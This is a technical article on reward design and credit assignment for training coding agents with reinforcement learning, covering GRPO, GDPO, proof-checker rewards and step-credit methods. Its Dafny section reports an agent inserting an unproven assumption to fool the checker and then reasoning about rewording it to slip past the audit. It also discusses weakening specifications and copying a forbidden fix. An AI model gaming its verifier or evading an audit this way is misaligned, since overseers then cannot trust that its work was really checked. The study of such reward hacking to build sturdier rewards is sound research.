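A checklist of $N$ items carries $N$ bits only if attempts meet each item half the time and the items are independent. Real checklists rarely carry nearly that much. Suppose 30% of attempts at the clock-change bug edit the helper. Of those, 80% get the weekly totals right, compared with 5% of the rest. The older tests still pass in 95% of attempts, and 98% add no dependency. If the last two items are independent of everything else, the four items carry about 0.88, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.14 bits, or 1.7 bits in total. The second item adds little because the first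 largely predicts it, and the last two add little because nearly every attempt meets them.

Turning the checklist into a number can lose more information. If the reward is the share of items met, an attempt that breaks an old test and an attempt that adds a dependency may both get 0.75. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward, and the verdict affects the weights only through the advantage, so training can't treat the two attempts differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls the scalar reward an information bottleneck for this reason. A score with a thousand equally likely values would carry almost 10 bits, but it still couldn't identify which line is wrong. Using the content of a diagnosis requires training on the text itself.

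More bits also don't always make a verdict better. A random number between 0 and 1 has high entropy but carries no information about the code. A reviewer's style score may vary widely between attempts but be nearly useless for telling whether the patch works.

### Checklist pass rate or overall score

The Qwen team relied mainly on the overall score from the repository evaluator in *The Verification Horizon*, because the checklist pass rate counts every item equally. The overall score can give more weight to a broken import than to a missing help message, and the team reports that it follows the hidden test results much more closely than the pass rate does.

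The paper's results only partly support this. The table below gives each measure's average correlation (Pearson's $r$) with the hidden test results, for the five sets of instructions the Qwen team tried with Qwen-Plus. Each row adds to the instructions in the row above.

| Instruction added | Overall score | Checklist pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| Test the whole project end to end | 0.525 | 0.623 |
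| Don't repair, reuse tests or make excuses | 0.556 | 0.599 |
| Read only what is needed | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| Long lists of rules and prohibited commands | 0.541 | 0.516 |

The checklist did better under the first three sets, and the overall score did better under the last two. Rank correlations follow the same pattern. With the fourth set, the overall score also did better for all four models the team tried as evaluators, including Claude Opus 4.7 (0.708 against 0.662), but the checklist has the highest figure in the table.

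The team's choice of instructions may have favoured the overall score, because the team compared sets of instructions mainly by measures computed from that score, such as how often the best project scored highest. If the team had tuned the instructions for the checklist, it might have stopped at the second set. Each correlation is also computed from at most four versions of a project, then averaged over about a hundred projects, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The argument that checklist items differ in importance is still sound, but a trainer can also account for this by weighting the items, as Raghavendra and colleagues did in their rubrics.

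### Three ways to combine the parts

Suppose a verdict on the clock-change task has four parts: the hidden test results, four checklist items, a style score from 0 to 1, and a flag for breaking the task's rules. The checklist requires a change in the helper, correct times for the helper's other callers, a new regression test, and no unrelated edits. Attempt A fixes the helper but leaves in debugging code and adds no test. Attempt B is tidy and edits the right function but gets a sign wrong. Attempt C copies the maintainer's published fix, which the rules forbid.

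| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | pass | fail | pass |
| Checklist items met | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Style | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rule broken | no | no | yes |
| Weighted sum | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Gated sum | 0.56 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Priority order | 1.42 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

The weighted sum gives 0.3 for passing the tests, 0.1 for each checklist item and up to 0.3 for style, and subtracts 0.2 for breaking a rule. It ranks the copied fix first and the only honest working patch last. If these were the only rollouts in the group, A would get an advantage of −0.08 and C would get +0.13.

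The gate uses the same sum but gives zero reward unless the tests pass. That puts B last, where most users would want it, but C still ranks first. The gate also brings back the problem of groups with no successes, so the checklist would have no effect on the tasks where partial credit could help most.

A strict priority order ranks attempts by rule-breaking first, then tests, then the checklist, then style. A trainer can write it as a sum by spacing the weights so that the lower parts together never outweigh a higher one. The last row of the table uses −2 for a broken rule, 1 for the tests, 0.2 per checklist item and 0.1 for style. A now comes first and C last, but style becomes almost irrelevant unless the attempts tie on everything else. B also gets a slightly positive advantage (+0.03) despite failing the tests, because the cheating attempt lowers the average.

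Adjusting the weights on the parts of a reward can have little effect when one part is much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

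They then tried a gate that withheld the length reward from incorrect answers. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME problems from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. The model had started at 55.4% accuracy with 85.6% of its answers over the limit, so the gate recovered some of the accuracy lost to the length reward.

### When every attempt is correct

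GRPO may still divide the combined reward by the group's standard deviation, which can undo a careful choice of weights. In the earlier example of eight passing rollouts, this division turned a 0.01 deduction for an untidy comment into an advantage of −2.65. Cursor left this step out of Composer 2 to avoid this problem.

The size of the effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only four of the eight rollouts pass, the untidy rollout's advantage is just 0.02 below that of a tidy pass. If all eight pass, the gap is 3.0, which is 150 times as large for the same comment. As the agent improves during training and more groups consist only of passes, a growing part of each update comes from differences in comments. If the 0.01 difference was random variation in a model's style scores, that part of the update is noise.

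GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each part of the reward separately before adding them up. For parts $k$ with weights $w_k$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k}{\sigma_k}$$

followed by a further normalisation over the whole batch. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives one reason to do this: if the parts are summed first, a part that varies a lot can dominate the total whatever weights the trainer intended. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO for a search agent.

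Liu and colleagues emphasise a different problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to different combinations of rewards. Suppose there are two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and the first rollout gets 0 on both. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second rollout gets 1 on one reward or on both (using the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$). GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

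The GDPO paper counts how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and treats a higher count as a more precise signal. This argument is weak on its own, because extra distinctions help only if they are the right ones. The paper also says GDPO gives non-zero advantages for rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) over three rollouts, but with equal weights the two rewards' advantages cancel exactly.

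GDPO reduces the problem Cursor describes but doesn't remove it. If style has a weight of 0.1, the untidy rollout gets −0.26 from style before the batch step, which is much better than −2.65. But the penalty would be the same if the style deduction were 0.5 instead of 0.01, and it applies even in groups where the test results differ.

In one of the experiments, leaving out the division did harm. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the required output format. They averaged the results over five runs.

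| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but a more specific explanation seems likely. When the attempts in a group tie on correctness, the division magnifies any difference in format to full size. Without the division, the format reward is small beside a correctness reward with six times its range. The amplification that Cursor wanted to avoid may be what taught this model the format. Amplification is useful when the model must learn the remaining difference, but harmful when that difference is something like an untidy comment.

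For coding, Liu and colleagues combined three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only when all tests pass, and a reward for code that compiles and runs without crashing. On CodeContests problems, GRPO and GDPO both reached 65.6% of tests passed, and GDPO produced fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%). Adding the third reward reduced errors more than changing the normalisation did, since 14.1% of programs had errors when GRPO was used without it. These were single answers to contest problems, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hundreds of turns.

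### Extra rewards and the price of length

Composer 2 needs a careful way to handle small differences because its reward has many small parts. Cursor rewards coding style and clear communication and penalises poor use of tools, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also adds rewards during training when unwanted habits appear. At one point the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

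The length penalty is meant to make the model quick on easy requests while leaving it time for hard ones:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ measures effort as a weighted combination of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls and final message, the tokens in tool output, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The settings $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the penalty curve. Each extra unit of effort adds $(1+kx)^{-q}$ to the penalty, an amount that starts at 1 and falls as the rollout gets longer.

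With $k = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, the first ten units of effort add 8.3 to the penalty, while ten more units after the first hundred add only 2.9. Cursor reasons that users notice every unnecessary step in a task that needs only a few tool calls, but hardly notice one more step among hundreds. Under this penalty, the model learned, among other things, to make several tool calls in parallel.

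A length penalty that applies to every rollout has a drawback on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail, the penalty is the main thing that separates them, and the shortest failure gets the highest advantage. An agent could learn to give up early. The reward in *Beyond the Verdict*, which trains a model to judge solutions to programming-contest problems, avoids this with a gate. It subtracts 0.6 from a rollout only under three conditions:

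- The rollout earned at least 0.9 out of 1.
- It is longer than three quarters of the best-scoring rollouts in its group.
- At least a quarter of the group shares the top score.

Even this penalty shortened useful work when it stayed on throughout training. The median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns from ten to seven, and the share of faulty programs for which the judge found a working counterexample from 62.3% to 59.1%. Without any penalty, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 updates, and the share of rollouts that timed out or otherwise aborted nearly doubled to 26.6%. The researchers settled on alternating phases with and without the penalty.

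### Paying for evidence

*Beyond the Verdict* focuses on which part of a structured verdict should earn the reward. Its judge, a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter, reads a problem and one candidate program and can run its own tests in a sandbox. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and a short script that prints an input on which the program should fail. A separate system runs the candidate on the official tests and on that input.

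When the reward depended only on the verdict, validation accuracy stayed at 56% to 58% and the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to less than one. This is consistent with a judge that answers "wrong" by default because 85% of the training programs are wrong, and a verdict that is the same for every program gives no information about which programs are correct.

The researchers then moved most of the reward to the evidence. For a program that really is wrong, the judge earns:

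| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict is that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The input it prints is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| The type of failure matches the official result | 0.05 |

A judge that correctly approves a program earns the full 1.00 without supplying a script, because no single input can prove a program correct. On the training data, a judge that always answered "wrong" and supplied no script would now average about 0.04, and one that always approved would average 0.15.

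With the new reward, Arbiter's rate of finding working counterexamples rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and its verdict accuracy on a new set of contest programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The earlier figure of 56% to 58% comes from a validation set of hard problems, so it isn't directly comparable with the 87.4%. The collapse in tool use is stronger evidence that the verdict-only reward was the problem.

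A counterexample can reveal a bug that the official tests missed. One program with full marks used zero to mean that no minimum was set, although zero was also a legal minimum. Arbiter found a 14-byte input that triggered the bug. The reward adds 0.10 for such cases, so proving a bug earns more than agreeing with the tests.

Training gave Arbiter no reward for a correct diagnosis and only penalized diagnoses longer than 1,000 tokens, by 0.05. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of its diagnoses and judged 83% correct. When a diagnosis came with a counterexample and the program compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore a reasonable proxy for a correct diagnosis. The programmers checked only the trained judge's diagnoses, so it's not clear how much training improved them.

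The researchers also gave parts of the verdict to other models that were trying to repair the programs. In ten of twelve comparisons, the diagnosis led to better repairs than the counterexample script. On the hardest problems, with one submission allowed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 32.8 points with the diagnosis, 26.3 with the script, and 30.4 with both. The script is still the better basis for a reward because a program can check it.

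### Partial credit from a proof checker

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines partial credit with a strict priority order. The main experiments use Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The agent receives the specification and writes the program and the annotations the checker needs to complete the proof. It has 20 turns to run the checker, read the errors and submit as often as it likes, and its best submission counts.

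The checker breaks a proof into obligations, such as showing that a function returns what its specification promises or that an array index stays in range. Before the attempt begins, the training system counts the obligations in each category $c$ that the task requires. If a candidate satisfies a share $r_c$ of them, its partial score is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Because the counts are fixed in advance, the agent can't raise its score by adding trivial obligations. When the agent has to write the whole program, promised results have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25.

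Equal weights can rank attempts in the wrong order. Suppose a task is scored only on promised results, safety and termination. One candidate has all of its safety and termination obligations proved but none of its promised results. Another has half of its promised results and two thirds of its safety obligations proved, but nothing about termination. With equal weights they score 0.67 and 0.39, so the candidate with no promised results proved ranks first. With the weights above they score 0.43 and 0.48, so the second candidate ranks first.

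An agent can also satisfy the checker by cheating. It can weaken the specification, or insert a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An audit of every submission looks for both, and its result overrides the checker's. The full reward is

$$s = \Omega + 2\,[\text{verified and audit passed}] - [\text{specification changed}] - 3\,[\text{proof assumed}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A complete honest proof scores at least 2, an honest partial attempt between 0 and 1, a changed specification between −1 and 0, and an assumed proof at most −2. Submitting nothing scores −1.5. Ma and colleagues describe this as below any genuine attempt and above any dishonest one, but a changed specification scores higher than silence. In practice this probably matters little, since an honest attempt that doesn't even compile gets 0.

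In one training episode, the agent worked out that no program could satisfy the specification and inserted an unproven assumption. The checker then reported every obligation as satisfied, which would have earned the full bonus, but the audit changed the reward to the largest penalty. On the next turn, the agent reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. Over training, audit failures fell to near zero on the Dafny tasks, but as with the Qwen team's monitor, that figure excludes any tricks the audit misses. The audit checks for assumed proofs using a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss those that use constructs not on the list.

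The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench programs for which a 35-billion-parameter model's completion passed both the checker and the audit. In the easier task, the model is given a correct program and only has to write the annotations.

| Training | Annotations only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
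| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Part of the last result comes from a second model that rewrites the annotations in each submission. This model was trained on annotations and then frozen, and its rewrites can raise but not lower the submission's score. The pass-or-fail run also used a second model, trained with pass-or-fail rewards. The graded reward reached 88.7% without a second model, so the second model explains little of the gap. Ma and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its results on the same 124 held-out programs, which somewhat inflates the figures for every method.

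They attribute the gap to the graded reward's ability to rank attempts even when every attempt in a group fails. That is surely part of the reason, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of the programs in both tasks, and the graded reward barely helped in one of them. Whole groups may fail more often in one task than in the other, which the average pass rate would not show. Partial progress may also be a better guide when the agent has to write the program as well as the proof.

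Ma and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation, which is less risky with this reward. In a group where every attempt fails, the division magnifies differences in how much of the proof each attempt completed. In a group where every attempt succeeds, the scores differ only by small deductions for wasted turns, because the reward has no style component.

They also trained the model on real bug reports from Python projects, where it had to submit a repository patch and a proved model of the required behaviour. The patch's score was the share of the bug's failing tests that it fixed, minus the share of previously passing tests that it broke, plus a bonus for a complete fix. Under that rule, both the failed clock-change patch and an empty patch would get 0 instead of 0.99. The share of held-out bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% with the helper and from 62.4% to 68.8% without it, though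 the run without the helper showed no statistically clear trend over training. Each of these tasks came with a formal specification, which a trainer would have to write before using the method on an ordinary bug report.

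## Estimating which steps deserve the credit

GRPO spreads a rollout's grade evenly over its turns, however carefully the trainer chose that grade. A training method must estimate each turn's contribution before it can treat the mistaken edit at turn 3 of the clock-change rollout differently from the useful work around it.

### Credit relative to an alternative

A step's credit is the expected difference in outcome between the action the agent took and a stated alternative, starting from the same state. Zhang's survey defines it along these lines:

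$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid z, a'], \qquad a' \sim q$$

Here $z$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the action taken, and $a'$ is an alternative action drawn from the distribution $q$. The same policy finishes both versions of the rollout, and the same verifier scores them.

A step's credit depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that at turn 3 the agent opens the time-conversion helper in just under half of its attempts and edits the report module in the rest. It passes 60% of the time after opening the helper and 2% of the time after editing the module, so its average pass rate from that point is 30%. Editing the module has a credit of −0.28 relative to that average, which is the advantage defined earlier. Its credit is −0.58 relative to opening the helper and about zero relative to a different wrong edit to the same module. Credit also depends on which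 agent finishes the task, since a stronger one might notice the mistake at turn 20 and recover.

Zhang shows that a trainer can get an unbiased estimate of a step's credit by restoring the exact state before the step, running both actions, letting the same policy finish each one, and averaging the difference in reward. The state has to include everything that can affect the result, such as files, installed packages and running processes. Feeding the transcript back to the model restores none of these. Zhang also recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ by chance.

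The other result is that text logs alone can leave even the sign of the credit unknown. In Zhang's example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's action always equals it. The visible history is always the same, and the reward is always 1. For example, suppose half of the containers have an old time-zone database and half have a new one, and the log doesn't record which. Following an instruction that the log also omits, the agent always uses method 0 with the old database and method 1 with the new one, and every rollout passes.

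| | Method 0, old database | Method 1, new database | Method 0, new database | Method 1, old database | Credit of method 1 over method 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | pass | pass | never tried | never tried | unknown |
| Possible world A | pass | pass | fail | pass | +0.5 |
| Possible world B | pass | pass | pass | fail | −0.5 |

In world A, method 1 always works and method 0 works half the time. In world B it is the other way round. Both worlds produce exactly the same logs, so collecting more logs wouldn't show which world is the real one. Running each method once in each kind of container, four runs in total, would settle the question.

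Logs can be enough under stronger conditions. The recorded state must capture whatever influenced both the agent's choice and the outcome, and both actions being compared must occur in that state. Unless these conditions have been shown to hold, Zhang treats scores from value networks and judging models as predictions or proxies, which may still be useful for training.

### Branching from saved states

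The most direct way to measure credit is to save the environment before a turn and let the agent continue from there several times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* used such continuations to find the decisive steps in failed runs. Doing this throughout training would take a great deal of compute. Scoring one 64-turn rollout with eight continuations per turn, each averaging half a rollout, would require the equivalent of 256 full rollouts. Even with eight continuations, a pass rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the large drop at turn 3 would be less than two standard errors.

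Tree methods branch at only a few points. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a branch from a random turn as half a rollout. On that basis, $M$ complete rollouts with $N$ branches each cost about as much as $G$ ordinary rollouts when

$$M\left(1 + \frac{N}{2}\right) \approx G$$

Two complete rollouts with six branches each would give 14 outcomes for the compute of eight complete rollouts, though with only two independent beginnings. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the saving comes from generating the shared prefix once, so it is small when the branch comes early. Eight separate 64-turn rollouts take 512 turns. Eight branches take 386 turns if they start after turn 18, a typical place for a decisive mistake, and 498 if they start after turn 2.

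Most steps are also bad places to branch. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) points out that once the outcome is settled, branches mostly end the same way and so give almost no information about credit. In the failed clock-change rollout, the outcome is already settled at nearly every step after turn 3. The paper proposes branching just before the step where the model's belief about the answer changes most. Reading those beliefs takes about 1% of each step's compute on mathematics problems and under 5% on code.

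By the time a coding agent reaches its first high-risk step, it may already be unlikely to recover. *FLARE* (2026), a system for diagnosing coding agents' mistakes, took real-repository tasks that an agent had failed, restored the environment to that step, and let the agent continue without advice. This rescued 0.5% of the tasks with one branch and 1.2% with five, while starting again from the beginning rescued 7.8% and 13.7%, respectively.

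Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the cost by replaying a random subset of decisions. A predictor first gives every decision an estimated credit $d$. The system then selects the decision for replay with probability $q$. If it is selected, the system runs the chosen action and an alternative from the restored state, which gives an observed difference $D$. The credit is

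$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the system replayed the decision and 0 otherwise. If $d = -0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and the replay gives $D = -1$, the credit is −4.6. Without a replay it stays at −0.1. Averaged over the random selection, it comes to −1, as it should, but individual corrections can be very large.

The system has to choose the alternative using only the history. If the choice also depended on the agent's action, the system could make bad actions look good by pairing them with even worse alternatives.

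Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching and reading passages. An answer counted only if it was correct and cited the complete supporting evidence. On two benchmarks, replay scored 4.9 and 5.8 percentage points higher than training that used the same number of tokens on ordinary rollouts. It also scored 4.2 and 3.9 points higher than a method with the same replay access but without the correction. Each method had eight paired runs, which makes this unusually careful evidence that branching can be a better use of tokens than ordinary rollouts.

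The retrieval service in those tasks is easy to restore. A coding agent's container is harder, because a faithful copy needs its disk and the memory of anything still running. A commit is quick to make but is only a partial checkpoint. It doesn't restore a package the agent installed at turn 1, the contents of a test database, or a server that is still running the old code. Any of these could have the same effect as the hidden time-zone database.

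### Comparing rollouts that pass through the same state

Some methods avoid branching by looking for finished rollouts that happened to reach the same state. GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, groups steps that follow identical observations and compares what happened afterwards. For a step $t$ in such a group, the step advantage is

$$A^S_t = \frac{g_t - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_t$ is the later reward, discounted so that distant rewards count less, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. GiGPO adds this to the whole-run advantage with a fixed weight.

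Suppose six of the eight clock-change rollouts make exactly the same wrong edit and then all fail. Their next steps start from the same state and lead to the same result, so each gets a step advantage of zero, ignoring the discount. Zero is correct for competent work done after the mistake. But if the six agents each name a variable differently, their repositories no longer match and their next steps can't be compared.

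RTMC (Rollout-Tree Monte Carlo) also pools finished rollouts. It averages the later reward for each pair of state and action, then subtracts the average for the state. According to *Back to the Definition* (2026), this is essentially the same estimate as GiGPO's. To find more matches, RTMC uses compact signatures of states and actions, while a related method, GraphGPO, measures progress by a state's distance from successful ones, as *OpCredit* (2026) describes. Looser matching gives more comparisons but makes it more likely that two states treated as identical differ in something important. For example, two repositories can both produce the message "1 failed" for unrelated reasons.

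Most of the evidence for these methods comes from two simulations. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks through text commands, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, in at most 50 steps. In WebShop, it searches a simulated store and buys a product, often within 15 steps. Observations often repeat in both. For example, a drawer in ALFWorld looks the same whenever the agent opens it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO succeeds on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% of WebShop tasks. With GiGPO, it succeeds on 86.7% and 67.4%.

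*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes these figures from earlier work and proposes a method called GACA, which varies the mixture of whole-run and step credit:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)A^E_t + \lambda_t A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

$A^E_t$ is the whole-run advantage. The score $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's message was, based on the model's token probabilities, relative to the average for that rollout. A message twice as surprising as average gets only step credit. The idea is that an agent is less predictable where it has a real choice.

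The paper's own comparisons use ALFWorld and the smaller model:

| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Whole run only | 85.94% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.05% |
| GACA | 96.88% |
| GACA with surprise scores shuffled within each rollout | 88.54% |

Mixing the two kinds of credit clearly helped. The evidence for varying the mixture is weaker, because GACA's 3.8-point gain over the best fixed mixture amounts to about five of the 128 evaluation tasks, and its score comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint. Comparisons between papers are even less certain. GiGPO's ALFWorld score rises from 86.7% to 93.3% in a later paper with an updated framework, a bigger change than GACA's gain.

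### Matching commands instead of repositories

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (Su and Wen, 2026) argues that matching states works poorly for command-line agents because nearly every observation can be unique. Its method, A³, compares commands instead. It parses each shell command into a syntax tree, reduces the tree to a short signature, and measures how many edits would turn one signature into another. It clusters rollouts that have similar command sequences at the same turn.

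A³ adds two step-level terms to the whole-run advantage. The first compares a rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its cluster. The second compares the average reward of a branch of similar commands with the average over all branches that start from a similar history.

Su and Wen trained Qwen3-14B on tasks such as finding information in files and editing them, with at most six steps per rollout. The table gives exact-match scores on ShellOps, their own task collection, and on ShellOps-Pro, a harder set that the agent didn't train on. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, uses only whole-run credit. σ-Reveal is a separate tool that selects which files to show the agent at the start.

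| Method | Text answers | File edits | Both | ShellOps-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 25.5% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 24.4% |
| GiGPO | 24.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| A³ | 46.5% | 26.5% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| A³ with σ-Reveal | 48.5% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 29.9% |

GiGPO's large lead in ALFWorld's simulated households mostly disappears in shell tasks. On text answers, it scored below GSPO in five of the six task collections Su and Wen tested. It did better than GSPO on ShellOps-Pro, so matching states can help in a shell, but the ALFWorld results are a poor guide to how much.

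A³ roughly doubled the ShellOps scores, but on ShellOps-Pro it scored below GiGPO unless σ-Reveal also chose the files, so the gain from credit assignment may not extend to harder tasks. In the ablation, which averages over several task collections, removing both step terms, and with them all step credit, lowered the text-answer score from 44.5% to 39.0%. Reducing the maximum command sequence length from three to two instead lowered it to 29.8%. Either the method is very sensitive to this setting or the scores vary a lot between training runs.

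A³'s signatures also omit much of what distinguishes one repair from another. Suppose all eight clock-change agents use the same kind of editing command at turn 3, two on the helper and six on the report module. The commands differ mainly in their file paths, so A³ could put all eight in one cluster. The cluster comparison would then give +0.86 to the passes and −0.29 to the failures, the same values leave-one-out gives without step credit. Su and Wen acknowledge that similarly structured commands can have different effects.

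### Learned value functions

A value network, or critic, reads the history and predicts the final reward. The simplest way to get step credit from it is to take the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

After the last step, the actual reward replaces the prediction. The credits then add up to $R - V(h_1)$, so the critic's later predictions affect only how this total is divided among the steps. For the failed clock-change rollout, the total is −0.30. If the critic overestimates the value after turn 10 by 0.1, turn 10 gets 0.1 too much credit and turn 11 gets 0.1 too little.

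A critic uses fewer resources than branching because it makes one prediction per step and doesn't require copying containers. But it must learn to make predictions from very long histories, and it can't account for the contents of files that never appeared in them. Many practitioners consider critics too inaccurate, which is one reason GRPO became popular.

In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make critics reliable enough in three ways. They use a critic's predictions on a problem only once the critic is accurate on that problem. They show the critic the solution from an earlier successful attempt, if there is one. They assign credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens, so that the critic has a meaningful amount of work to evaluate. Chunks this large make the predictions easier but the credit coarser, because a chunk that contains both a good diagnosis and a bad edit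 gets a single value.

### Re-scoring steps in hindsight

Hindsight methods use the outcome to reconsider the actions that led to it. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)} = \frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)}$$

If an action is less common in successful attempts than in all attempts, it lowers the chance of success. In the example, the agent edits the report module in 52% of all attempts but only 3.5% of successful ones. Their ratio is about 0.067, and multiplying it by the 30% average pass rate gives the 2% pass rate for attempts with that edit.

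The formula is exact, but using it requires estimating how likely the action was given success. HCAPO, a March 2026 method in Zhang's survey, extends this approach to language agents by using a model for the verification. This requires extra model calls on a finished rollout, but no new interaction with the environment.

In a simpler version, a judge labels the steps after seeing the result. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one such method, CriticSearch, as a baseline on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. The baseline combines 75% whole-run advantage with 25% credit from a fixed GPT-5.4 mini judge. If the judge's output is invalid, the baseline uses GRPO for the whole group.

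Showing a judge the outcome helps it look for the cause, but can also lead it to mark harmless steps in a failed run as faulty. *TrajAudit*'s tool tended to attribute the failure to the later step where a bad plan first became visible. A judge that makes the same error would leave the plan uncorrected.

### Scoring each step with a judge

A judge can also score each step using only what came before it. Such judges are usually called process reward models. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a fixed model that reads the task and a log of the rollout. It returns the probability that each step made progress. Scoring a fifty-step rollout takes a few seconds. The system then adds this step credit to the usual advantage.

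This works even when all eight attempts fail, but the paper acknowledges a bias. One version of the credit calculation compares each step's score with the average over all steps in the group, so kinds of action that usually score well become more common in every situation. If the judge gives test runs 0.9 and the group's average is 0.6, every test run gets positive credit, including the fifth in a row on unchanged code.

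A high progress score also doesn't establish that a step made a difference. As Meng and colleagues note, a step can look entirely reasonable and change nothing about the outcome. The judge would probably approve turns 4 to 63 of the clock-change rollout, which competently carry out a mistaken plan. (Written hints can go further and correct particular tokens within a step.)

### SWE-TRACE and FLARE

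Two of the best-known attempts to bring process rewards to repositories don't actually give different steps different advantages in reinforcement learning. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, train what they call a process reward model, but it scores the finished rollout against a rubric for that task. The criteria cover which files the agent should look at, what kind of edit it should make, and whether it works without repeating itself. Passing rollouts always get a higher reward than failing ones:

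$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a pass earns at least 0.75 and a failure at most 0.25.

Han and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the same fine-tuned model.

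| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting point | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% |

Adding the rubric raised scores by 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points over tests alone and cut the tokens used per task by about a tenth. But training on tests alone lowered the smaller model's score, so training with the rubric left it only 1.1 points above where it started.

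SWE-TRACE compares steps most directly at an earlier stage, when it prepares examples for fine-tuning. At each step, a stronger model proposes several actions, such as inspecting a file or making an edit. The system tries each one in a sandboxed branch and keeps the one that makes the most progress, measured partly by the tests and by how close the agent gets to the faulty code. It can measure that closeness because the bugs are artificial and the correct place for the repair is known. Fine-tuning on these examples instead of ordinary successful rollouts raised one model's score from 33.6% to 37.8% and another's from 56.4% to 59.2%. A later pass also deleted unnecessary actions from the examples, so choosing better steps may account for only part of the gain.

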